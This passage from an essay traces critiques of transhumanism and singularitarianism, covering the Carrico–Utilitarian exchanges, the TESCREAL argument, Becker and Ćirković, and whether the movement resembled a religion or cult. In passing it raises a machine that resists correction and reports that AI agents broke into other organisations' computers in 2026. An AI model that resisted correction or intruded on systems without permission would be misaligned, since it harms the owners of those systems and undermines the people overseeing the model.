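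Utilitarian asked what singularitarians should do instead. Jobs at Greenpeace, UNICEF, the IEET and Barack Obama's campaign could hardly all do equal good, so Utilitarian wanted to know which was best. Utilitarian estimated that a career's income spent on cheap treatments such as rehydration salts could prevent the deaths of more than 50,000 African children. Fehlinger answered that expecting to affect the chance of human extinction was unhealthy, and that a rich person should drop the guilt and find something really interesting to do, "even if it's collecting hubcaps". Utilitarian replied that if collecting hubcaps was acceptable, Fehlinger could not blame singularitarians for neglecting civil rights.

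Fehlinger had no good reply to this, but Carrico could have given one. He thought the best way to prepare for tomorrow's problems was to solve today's together and keep a record of what worked, and he did not think people should do whatever they liked. Such preparation could plausibly work for problems that resemble earlier ones, such as a new drug or a new kind of pollution. It is less plausible for a machine that might resist correction, which was the case singularitarians cared about.

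### What Utilitarian conceded

In October, Utilitarian posted a ten-point list of Carrico's views and agreed with a surprising number of them. Utilitarian accepted that some superlative promises, such as immortality and an economy without scarcity, were almost certainly impossible, and that enthusiasts for nanotechnology neglected politics. Utilitarian also agreed that many transhumanists gave too little weight to mainstream scientists' doubts, that Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss had been making extravagant forecasts for years, and that ordinary companies, universities and governments would probably develop the important technologies. They have done so with AI. Utilitarian found the movement's libertarian dogmatists frustrating too, but did not share their ideology and so took little interest in attacks on it.

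The real disagreements were narrower. Carrico thought that campaigning against ageing itself aroused needless opposition and sounded like an advertisement for quack remedies. Utilitarian replied that campaigners on cancer and HIV had changed what governments paid for, and that radical demands could make a moderate proposal easier to accept. The example was the Longevity Dividend, a 2006 plan by four American researchers who wanted Congress to spend $3 billion a year on slowing ageing by about seven years. Utilitarian was not very confident that radical demands help in this way, a question that historians of medical campaigns could study.

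They also disagreed about the value of democracy, and evidence about machines could not have settled the disagreement. Carrico thought letting people decide on matters that affect them was good in itself, while Utilitarian thought it was good when it led to good results.

Another disagreement was about existential risk, which Utilitarian, following Bostrom, put ahead of nearly everything else. Carrico said he had no objection to democratic debate about such risks, but he thought the people discussing them had begun to sound like the officials running the war on terror. He feared that their warnings would justify more police power and more military contracts. He gave no examples, but a later paper by Bostrom shows that the argument could lead in the direction he feared. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considered what it would take to survive if small groups could one day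 destroy civilisation. One possibility was for everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could watch them continuously. Bostrom discussed the dangers of this and did not recommend building it now.

Carrico suggested that people who feared superintelligence were really worried about computer viruses. This baffled Utilitarian, who objected that a virus is not an agent with aims of its own. Carrico answered that all fears about technology are partly about having too much or too little power, and that singularitarians came closest to reality when they discussed malicious software. Superintelligence and viruses no longer look so far apart, because the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 acted like viruses in pursuit of a goal.

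The last point on the list was the intelligence explosion, which Carrico regarded as a religious idea. Utilitarian saw nothing religious in the possibility that a self-improving machine might go through a period of rapid feedback. Carrico answered several of the other points but not this one. It was the most important, because the exponent in the growth equation does not depend on anyone's religious attitude toward the result.

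### Two defences of the superlative

Most transhumanists denied that they were superlative, but Giulio Prisco, the Italian transhumanist who later reviewed Jones's e-book, accepted the label. In passages that Carrico quoted in his reply for the IEET, Prisco began from the view that nothing is supernatural. He concluded that bodies and minds are machines, which people could in principle understand, reproduce and improve. He believed he was the information in his brain, so he thought a computer could one day run him. He expected this by the end of the twenty-first century or in the next, too late for him, and had signed up for cryonics because "any finite probability is better than zero".

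Carrico replied that machines are things somebody has devised, and plenty of natural things are not machines. Calling the body a machine assumes, without argument, that somebody could devise a better one. He added that information always needs a physical carrier, as Hayles had argued. He also denied that the absence of a soul means cryonics must work in principle.

The dispute about the word "machine" is partly verbal, since Prisco could have said "physical system" instead. But that wording would not support his conclusion about uploading, because a thunderstorm is also a physical system and nobody can measure one well enough to copy it exactly. Rejecting the soul removes one obstacle to uploading and cryonics but leaves all the practical ones. Prisco's remark about probability is also true only if pursuing the chance means giving up nothing. On the other hand, Carrico described the believers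 as people who expected these technologies imminently, and Prisco had just said that he did not. Carrico complained with some justice that Prisco had not answered any of the five charges. They were mostly about how hopes like Prisco's affect public life, and Prisco had defended the hopes themselves.

Anissimov went further in 2009, in a post on Accelerating Future, part of which survives in Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance*. He called Carrico's three words "a perfect summary of what we want and need" and explained how to achieve them. Researchers would repair the molecular damage of ageing faster than it accumulated. Superintelligence might take decades or longer, and self-replicating machines would provide the abundance. He did not guarantee any of this within his readers' lifetimes, but he thought it "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation kept progressing.

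Carrico answered that these were not goals. Believing in them would not help any doctor, programmer or engineer do a better job, so he concluded that people mainly used them to show which group they belonged to. He told Anissimov that if transhumanism only meant better medicine, software and manufacturing, there was no need for a movement, because almost everyone was already in favour of those things. If it meant something else, he said, it had nothing to do with the science it claimed to support.

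The Longevity Dividend is a good counterexample. It was a budget request, not a religious hope, yet not everyone supported it. Most health research went to particular diseases, and conservatives such as Leon Kass objected to longer lives on principle. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, made a similar but more general reply. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009), he agreed with Carrico that superlativity was nonsense and did harm, but denied that transhumanism depended on it.

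Anissimov made a weaker argument when he wrote that the first step towards giving everyone a technology is to give it to someone. This is true, but the later steps may be political. Effective combinations of HIV drugs appeared in 1996 at over $10,000 a year per patient, and very few Africans could get them. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year. Patients' groups fought the patent holders over such copies, and foreign governments later paid to treat millions of people. Carrico's main point was that somebody has to do this political work, and Anissimov's plan left it out.

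### The Californian Ideology and the transhumanist left

Other critics on the left had connected high technology with free-market politics before Carrico. In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron of the University of Westminster described a faith that combined the hippies' love of personal freedom with businessmen's love of markets. Its believers expected computers to free everyone and governments to wither away. Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that American taxpayers had funded much of the industry, including the early internet, and they feared that the new freedom would mostly reach well-paid technical workers. They wanted a mixture of public investment, private business and voluntary work.

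Their description fits the Extropians of the same period, who believed in "spontaneous order". Carrico explained the connection psychologically. In a 2004 post that Fehlinger quoted on *The Superlative Summary*, he wrote that he suspected many libertarian technophiles wanted total control more than liberty, and preferred dreams of complete control over matter to the modest benefits that nanoscale manufacturing would soon bring. This may be true of some of them, but he offered no evidence, and plenty of people on the left have also dreamed of planning everything.

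Hughes agreed with much of the criticism. In IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, he traced a good deal of the movement's politics to "elitist, male, American libertarianism". He argued that people who cared only about individual liberty had little to say to anyone worried about safety or equality, and little interest in solidarity between enhanced and unenhanced people. His remedy was the democratic transhumanism of *Citizen Cyborg*. Carrico thought that regulation and equal access needed only ordinary democratic politics, but Hughes thought that the left would lose the argument about enhancement if it refused to take part.

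Some readers on the left wanted to work with both men. The P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism* recommended Carrico's summary of his views and praised his realism about politics. But Carrico had little patience with the democratically minded transhumanists whom the foundation's writer preferred.

### How libertarian were they?

When members of the Extropians' list complained in January 2006 that the World Transhumanist Association was socialist, Hughes posted the results of two surveys in which the association's members had described their own politics (*Politics of the WTA*, 2006). He sorted most of their labels into broad groups.

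| Members' politics | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 23% | 22% |
| Socialist | 14% | 17% |
| Progressive, green, social democrat or US-style liberal | 21% | 21% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| Conservative | 4% | 2% |
| Advocate of some future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other or not political | 24% | 19% |

Adding the second and third rows puts the left at 35 per cent in 2003 and 38 per cent in 2005, well ahead of the libertarians. Hughes counted "European liberals" as libertarians, and without them the libertarians fall to 17 and 15 per cent. Libertarians were still probably more common in the association than in the general public. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 11 per cent of American adults called themselves libertarians and knew what the word meant, but the comparison is rough because many of the association's members were not American.

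These figures come from Hughes, who was the association's executive director and was answering an accusation. His message does not give the number of replies or the share of members who sent one. Bostrom and Pearce had also founded the association partly for people put off by the Extropians' politics, so one would expect fewer libertarians there. In a later IEET survey with more than 400 replies, 48 per cent of respondents called themselves "technoprogressive", and nearly all of these also chose left-wing labels. But the respondents were readers of a left-leaning institute who had chosen to answer, so their answers are weak evidence about transhumanists in general.

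On LessWrong, by contrast, libertarians were the largest group among the about 160 readers who answered its first survey, which Scott Alexander, one of the site's best-known writers, ran in 2009. These respondents were also self-selected, and in larger surveys over the next few years liberals drew level with libertarians and then overtook them. Libertarians were therefore prominent in these communities, to varying degrees, but the evidence does not show that they were ever a majority.

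"Male" is by far the best supported of Hughes's adjectives. In the association's third survey, 90 per cent of respondents were men. Reynolds (2008) reported this figure in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, written for a Californian group that campaigns for stricter control of human genetic technology, but was more alarmed by two other answers. Almost a third expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic" social change by 2040, and only 46 per cent believed that humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Reynolds inferred that many members were happy to promote something they expected to end badly. But someone who expects an upheaval can join a movement to make that upheaval less harmful, and some of the other 54 per cent may have been unsure.

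Surveys also count everyone equally, even though donors and leaders have more influence. Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's most important backer in those years, wrote in a 2009 essay for the libertarian Cato Institute that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". His statement is better evidence for Carrico's worry than any membership figure, though it does not show that Thiel's money changed what the institute said about politics.

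Anissimov later moved in a similar direction. In November 2013 TechCrunch named him among the neoreactionaries, bloggers who thought democracy had done more harm than good and often favoured monarchy. This is only one man's history, although a critic could take it as confirmation of the third and fourth charges. Other members of the movement held different views. Scott Alexander, who belonged to the same community, had published the best-known rebuttal of neoreaction a few weeks earlier, and Hughes was still a democratic socialist after many years in the movement.

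### TESCREAL

Carrico had a small audience, but versions of his argument reached a much larger one in the 2020s. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once worked on existential risk, published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in 2024. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look forward to humanity's spread through the universe. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share members, funders and ideals, that the ideals descend from eugenics, and that they explain why so many rich people want AGI built.

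The links between people are real. Bostrom, for example, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, wrote "Astronomical Waste" and directed the institute that sponsored Overcoming Bias. The link to eugenics is also partly documented, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins don't determine whether it is right. Most transhumanists want parents to choose for themselves, whereas the eugenicists who did the greatest harm had the state sterilise people against their will. Gebru and Torres answered that individual choices can reproduce the same prejudices about who ought to be born. That is a good reason to ask what pressures parents are under, but it doesn't make parental choice the same as forced sterilisation.

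Treating the movements as one bundle also hides their biggest disagreement. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, while other people with the same intellectual history are trying to build one as fast as they can. That shared history can't explain why a company tries to build a superintelligence rather than oppose building one, and commercial competition probably explains more.

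Gebru and Torres also made an argument that does not depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry. Engineers can test a bridge or a drug because they know what it is for and under what conditions it has to work. Nobody can specify these for a machine meant to do everything, so nobody can test it properly. They concluded that people should build systems for particular purposes instead. Yudkowsky had used the example of smiles to illustrate a similar difficulty in specifying "friendly".

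### Becker and Ćirković

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, brought the criticism to general readers in *More Everything Forever* (2025), an attack on technology billionaires' plans for superintelligence and space settlements. Milan Ćirković, a Belgrade astronomer who co-edited the volume on global catastrophes for which Yudkowsky wrote about bias, replied in a furious review, *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He observed that conservatives such as Kass and Fukuyama had led the opposition at the turn of the century, but most of the hostility now came from the academic left.

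Ćirković accused Becker of contradicting himself. He argued that if superintelligence is an impossible fantasy, strict rules to stop companies from building it are unnecessary, and that if people can never leave Earth, there is no reason to worry that space travel will take money from better causes. Both pairs of claims are consistent, because attempting an impossible project can still use up money and electricity and hurt people, much as investors can lose their savings on a perpetual motion machine. Carrico had made this point to Tarleton in 2007. Ćirković would be right about a rule whose only purpose was to prevent superintelligence.

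They also disagreed about Mars. In a passage that Ćirković quotes, Becker argued that even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, people would be safer on Earth than in the kind of base Elon Musk wants to build, because everyone in the base would die once supplies stopped. Ćirković answered that any settlement would depend on Earth at first but could later support itself, as children do. Both claims are sound, but Becker's applies to an early base and Ćirković's to a later one. The important question is how many decades or centuries a base would need to become self-sufficient, and Ćirković refers his readers to other writers for the answer.

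Ćirković went too far when he suggested that critics of existential risk research had in effect sided with extinction. Someone can think that money for preventing extinction is badly spent without wanting humanity to die out. He was right that nobody can have any future, good or bad, if humanity dies out, but that doesn't establish which dangers are real or how much to spend on each. His own views also count against the idea of a single bundle. He is an enthusiastic transhumanist, yet he dismissed the claim that advanced AI will exterminate people as "unsupported nonsense" and preferred Hanson's view that such machines will be our descendants.

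Their last dispute was close to Carrico's main concern. Becker wrote that most of humanity's greatest problems are social and need social solutions. Ćirković replied that social solutions were technologies too, citing the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition of technology as "the active human interface with the material world". But calling laws and taxes technologies doesn't affect Becker's claim that more energy, more machines and more intelligence would probably not solve these problems. Fighting HIV took both technical and social work, since chemists had to find the drugs before anyone could argue about their price.

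## Was singularitarianism a religion or a cult?

Carrico often called the singularitarians a "Robot God Cult", and others had used the word before him. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) introduced the Extropians to readers of The Observer as a Californian "cult". Critics who used the word usually made three claims at once: that the Singularity resembles the Christian end of the world, that people believe in it because they fear death, and that the believers follow a guru. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, someone could hope for a digital heaven without joining a group, and a group with a tyrannical leader could still do sound scientific work.

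### The Rapture for nerds

Many American evangelicals expect the Rapture, when Christ will carry living believers up to heaven. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* quotes a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) who calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits MacLeod with first using the phrase. Stross was less sure. In Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion of the novel he wrote with Doctorow, he recalled MacLeod saying that he had got it from somewhere else. People who repeat the joke rarely mention that the nerds in MacLeod's book do get their Rapture and are still conscious afterwards.

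In IEEE Spectrum, Glenn Zorpette called the Singularity "the rapture of the geeks". He wrote of a "creed" and "singularity dogma", but he aimed this mainly at Kurzweil and conceded that some versions of the Singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff". Mitch Kapor, who has a bet with Kurzweil about the Turing test, called the Singularity intelligent design for people with an IQ of 140. Cory Doctorow, who interviewed Kurzweil in an article hosted by the Lifeboat Foundation, could not decide whether the Singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief. As he described it, those who were "pure and kosher" would live to see the moment when their flesh fell away. For Kurzweil, this purity was largely a matter of diet and supplements, which were meant to keep him alive until the technology arrived.

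Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison much more carefully in a 2008 article, "Apocalyptic AI", and a 2010 book of the same name. He compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and a few others with ancient Jewish and early Christian apocalypses. He found that both groups of writers felt out of place in the present world, expected a perfect one to replace it, and thought people would need new bodies to live there. The apostle Paul promised bodies that would not decay, while Moravec promised machine bodies. Geraci also did fieldwork among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, and among transhumanists in Second Life. His later article *There and Back Again* cites a conversation at Carnegie Mellon in June 2007 and emails from the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that Prisco and others founded in 2008 and called an "UNreligion".

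Geraci's parallels are real, but he found them in the authors most likely to supply them, such as Moravec and Kurzweil, who wrote as if evolution had more or less guaranteed a happy ending. People on the mailing lists were less reassuring. *Paths to the Singularity*, a message sent to SL4 in January 2002, predicted that everything knowable would soon be known and anything physically possible would be achievable, which is about as close to omniscience and omnipotence as physics allows. But it did not predict what the resulting being would want, and it suggested that the being might turn the Sun into a neutron star to get faster hardware, which is not an outcome a religious believer would hope for.

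Yudkowsky's account of how he changed his mind in 2002, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, also reads like a conversion story, with a sudden moment in which everything "fell into place". But in the Book of Revelation the reader knows who wins, while Yudkowsky says he learned that the future had no protector. Even if he followed the rules of science and was a nice person, he writes, "Nature was allowed to kill me".

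Adherents themselves disagreed about the comparison. Broderick (2012), an Australian writer who had published a book on the Singularity in 1997, wondered whether the coming change might be "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia but some secular mix of both" (the Parousia is Christ's return). Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, called the Singularity the opposite of religion because it meant confidence in human powers, not faith in supernatural ones. Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist, thought the religious attitude was an advantage because it would move otherwise apathetic people.

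James Hughes accepted part of the charge. He wrote a chapter on millennialism, the expectation that a perfect world will soon replace this one, for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which also included Yudkowsky's chapter on bias. Hughes treated some beliefs about the Singularity as a technological form of millennialism and described how such expectations distort judgement. They can make people too hopeful or too frightened, persuade them that nothing they do will matter, or convince a small group that it has been chosen to save everyone. He regarded these as biases to correct for and did not conclude that the dangers were imaginary. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, he later called transhumanism a modern expression of ancient hopes that people could express only through religion and magic before the Enlightenment.

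More recently, Horváth and Lovász argue in *Transhumanist Religious Experience* that transhumanism should count as a religion. They follow the psychologist William James and take religion to be a set of experiences that shape a person's identity, such as a feeling of transcendence or of access to hidden knowledge. Yudkowsky's moment of realisation might qualify, but the definition is broad enough that many mountaineering experiences might too. By this definition, the answer depends on what individual transhumanists have felt rather than on whether their forecasts are good, and a researcher would have to ask many of them to find out.

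Critics often cite the resemblance to religion as a reason to disbelieve the forecasts. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares warnings about AI with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. The list is good evidence that people are prone to making such predictions, so another one should carry little weight by itself. But only survivors can compile such a list, so every prediction of extinction on it was bound to be wrong, however large the danger was. A person's own record is more informative. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* points out that Yudkowsky moved his early date for the Singularity from 2021 to 2025, and that he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. He later disowned his early writings, but readers can still reasonably trust his dates less because of them.

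The content of Kurzweil's and Moravec's beliefs strongly resembles that of religion. The resemblance is only partial for Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who did not promise a happy ending. This is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it does not settle whether they are right, because expectations that resemble religious ones may rest on good evidence or on none.

### Were they just afraid of dying?

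Zorpette found the timetable most revealing. He wrote that someone obsessed with their own mortality has no use for a conscious computer 400 years from now and wants one within 25 years. A participant in Doctorow and colleagues quotes Kevin Kelly's observation that people who predict a very utopian future always expect it before they die.

Some leading figures said that they hated the idea of death. Kurzweil has talked of bringing back his father, who died in 1970, by building a computer version of him from letters and other records. Red Herring (1999), in a review of a book by the journalist Alex Heard, describes how Max More and Natasha Vita-More lamented that a friend had persuaded Timothy Leary that dying was "still an acceptable choice". Leary had been thinking of having himself frozen. Another couple told Heard that they took no exercise and ate all the red meat they wanted, because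 they expected science to make ageing irrelevant within 25 years.

According to Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd*, an over-optimistic article by another transhumanist provoked Anissimov in 2010 into writing a long rebuke of people who expected technology to solve all their problems. He told them to work out, go for a run or a hike, and sign up for cryonics if they wanted to. He thought relying on technology for everything was unrealistic until someone could build machines that repaired the body molecule by molecule. But he did not give up hope in technology. In another post, he described what he considered a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking, and credited the movement's conservative critics at The New Atlantis with prompting him. Yet in the same post he called it "unacceptable" that rifle bullets severely damage human tissue, and his critics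 replied that bullets are meant to damage people.

Whether the fear of death also influenced the predicted dates can be tested separately. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no tendency for people to put the date just before their own expected death. Over a third of the predictions fell between 15 and 25 years ahead, which may reflect a different bias, since such dates are near enough to interest an audience but far enough away that few people will remember to check them. Individual cases vary. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, will be 97 in 2045, so he might just live to see his predicted date if his supplements work. Prisco expected uploading to come too late for him. Yudkowsky cited other people's deaths, and at 20, when he set a target of 2010, he had little need to hurry for his own sake.

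Fear of death also explains only the optimistic forecasts. Yudkowsky came to think it likely that a machine would soon kill everyone, and being terrified of dying gives a person no obvious reason to believe that. One could extend the theory to cover his view, since apocalyptic religions also frighten their followers, but a theory that explains hope and terror equally well is hard to test.

In the comments on *The Superlative Summary*, Utilitarian gave the best short reply to arguments from motive, pointing out that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons, though only the antibiotics work. Fear of death can explain why someone was drawn to the subject, and perhaps why he accepted a weak argument too easily, but a reader still has to find the weak argument. The claim that fear of death drove belief is well supported for several prominent transhumanists, but there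 is very little evidence beyond anecdotes that it explains the beliefs of the movement as a whole, and Armstrong and Sotala's result counts against the version of the claim about predicted dates.

### Was there a guru?

In 1997 Jim Fehlinger was so taken with Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity* that he showed it to a woman at work. He later heard that she had asked whether it was "some kind of Scientology front". At the time he could not imagine how she had got that idea, but ten years later he thought she had been perceptive.

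Fehlinger told this story in the comments on *Superlative Church* (2007), a post in which Carrico argued that the movement was too much like a faith, with a heaven in mind and a few small churches. He objected to believers who thought they were doing science, not to faiths as such. He argued that when a shared expectation holds a group together, its members start to hear criticism of that expectation as an attack on themselves. Prisco gave this argument some support by comparing Carrico's attitude to transhumanists with homophobia, though he added that the suffering involved was not remotely comparable. Anne Corwin, who also identified with transhumanism, told Prisco that most transhumanists were comfortable, educated people who had never been beaten up for their views. Carrico was milder in *democracy at thetranshumapalooza* (2007), where he accepted that many transhumanists were harmless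 science-fiction enthusiasts.

Fehlinger took a stricter test from *The Guru Papers*, by Joel Kramer and Diana Alstad, which defines a cult as a group whose leader is considered infallible and cannot be challenged. To illustrate the atmosphere on SL4, he recalled that in 2004 a member called Michael Wilson had reproached himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to code an AI. Wilson had since recognized his mistake and would be more careful. Nobody on the list had seemed to find this outrageous, and Fehlinger did not think Wilson was joking.

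Fehlinger was quoting from memory and declined to look the message up. Yudkowsky tells a similar story in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* about an unnamed AI enthusiast, who may or may not have been Wilson. The man had been very impressed with evolutionary algorithms and, once persuaded of the danger, lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky considered the remark a trap because it flatters the speaker's sense of his own importance. If Fehlinger remembered correctly, his story shows that some people on SL4 had a wildly exaggerated idea of what an amateur could do, but it shows nothing about an infallible leader.

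Utilitarian responded to the definition by arguing that if the movement included Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Sandberg, Minsky and Moravec, it had no single guru, and that these people criticised one another a good deal. He said some had fans who were too uncritical, but the most capable of the less famous members did not treat anyone as infallible. When he added that the Singularity Institute could succeed only as a "nucleus" for much of the world's best relevant brainpower, Fehlinger asked whether he realised how much this sounded like "cultspeak". Utilitarian replied that he had meant nearly the opposite. He considered the present staff dispensable, and if they proved less competent than he thought, he would put his efforts elsewhere, perhaps into university chairs in machine ethics.

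The record supports Utilitarian on the movement as a whole. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued with Vinge on the Extropians' list about whether people could understand anything beyond his Singularity. Hanson disputed foom for years, and Goertzel attacked the institute's "Scary Idea" soon after directing its research. Fehlinger complained of pressure to conform to libertarian politics, but Hughes's surveys found more members on the left. Fehlinger also remembered people on the Extropians' list getting angry when anyone suggested that the universe might not be fundamentally digital. That sounds dogmatic, but people in most academic departments can be dogmatic in the same way.

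The Singularity Institute's own circle is a harder case, because Yudkowsky wrote its main ideas and controlled its forums. He removed Loosemore from SL4. In July 2010 Roko, the reader who had questioned his account of optimisers, posted an argument on LessWrong that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known about it and failed to help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and the site banned the subject for about five years. He later said that he had not accepted the argument but feared that a sound version of it could do harm. To outsiders, the threatened punishment resembled hell and the deleted post resembled a forbidden text. However, Yudkowsky tolerated open dissent, which a leader regarded as infallible would not have done. Many members objected to the deletion, and when Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong in 2012, they voted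 it among the site's highest-rated posts up to that time.

Yudkowsky had also given up an early attempt at orthodoxy. In a draft of his *Singularitarian Principles* he tried to make every principle an absolute test of who counted as a singularitarian, but he had to hedge each one so heavily that most were no longer interesting. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult" (2007) he argued that any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, tends to become cultish unless its members keep working against it, just as a house stays cooler than the street only while the air conditioning is running. A group should then be judged by what it does to resist, and his own record was mixed. Loosemore had proposed asking an outside expert to settle their quarrel, the kind of step that would have helped.

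Fehlinger's comparisons suggest what stronger evidence of a cult would look like. One was with NXIVM, a self-improvement company in New York State whose students called its founder, Keith Raniere, "Vanguard", bowed to him and wore scarves that showed their rank. The company sued a man who ran a website about cults. In 2019 a jury convicted Raniere of sex trafficking and racketeering, among other crimes, and former members said they had handed over compromising material that kept them from leaving. The transhumanist organisations of the 2000s had nothing like this, and people could leave the SL4 mailing list by unsubscribing. Corwin said that transhumanism was too diffuse and too tolerant of disagreement to resemble Scientology. Fehlinger replied that he had not found it tolerant and that it had would-be lords, but he conceded that no transhumanist organisation yet had the resources to treat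 its enemies as the Scientologists did.

Some worse things happened later, on a small scale. In 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, wrote on LessWrong that secrecy and constant talk of imminent catastrophe had contributed to her psychotic breakdown. Other members disputed her account of the causes. American investigators have linked several violent deaths between 2022 and 2025 to people around a blogger known as Ziz, who had been part of the Bay Area's rationalist circles. Rationalist organisations had shut the group out years earlier, and many rationalists call it a cult. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, an account of two years of criticising former colleagues, Émile Torres applies the term "apocalypse cult" much more widely, to a well-funded community in Silicon Valley. By Kramer and Alstad's definition that is wrong, since the people Torres has in mind disagree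 in public about nearly everything, including whether to build a superintelligent machine. But a community that tells young people they may be among the few who can save the world will probably attract some who are easily hurt, and a few would-be gurus who will exploit them.
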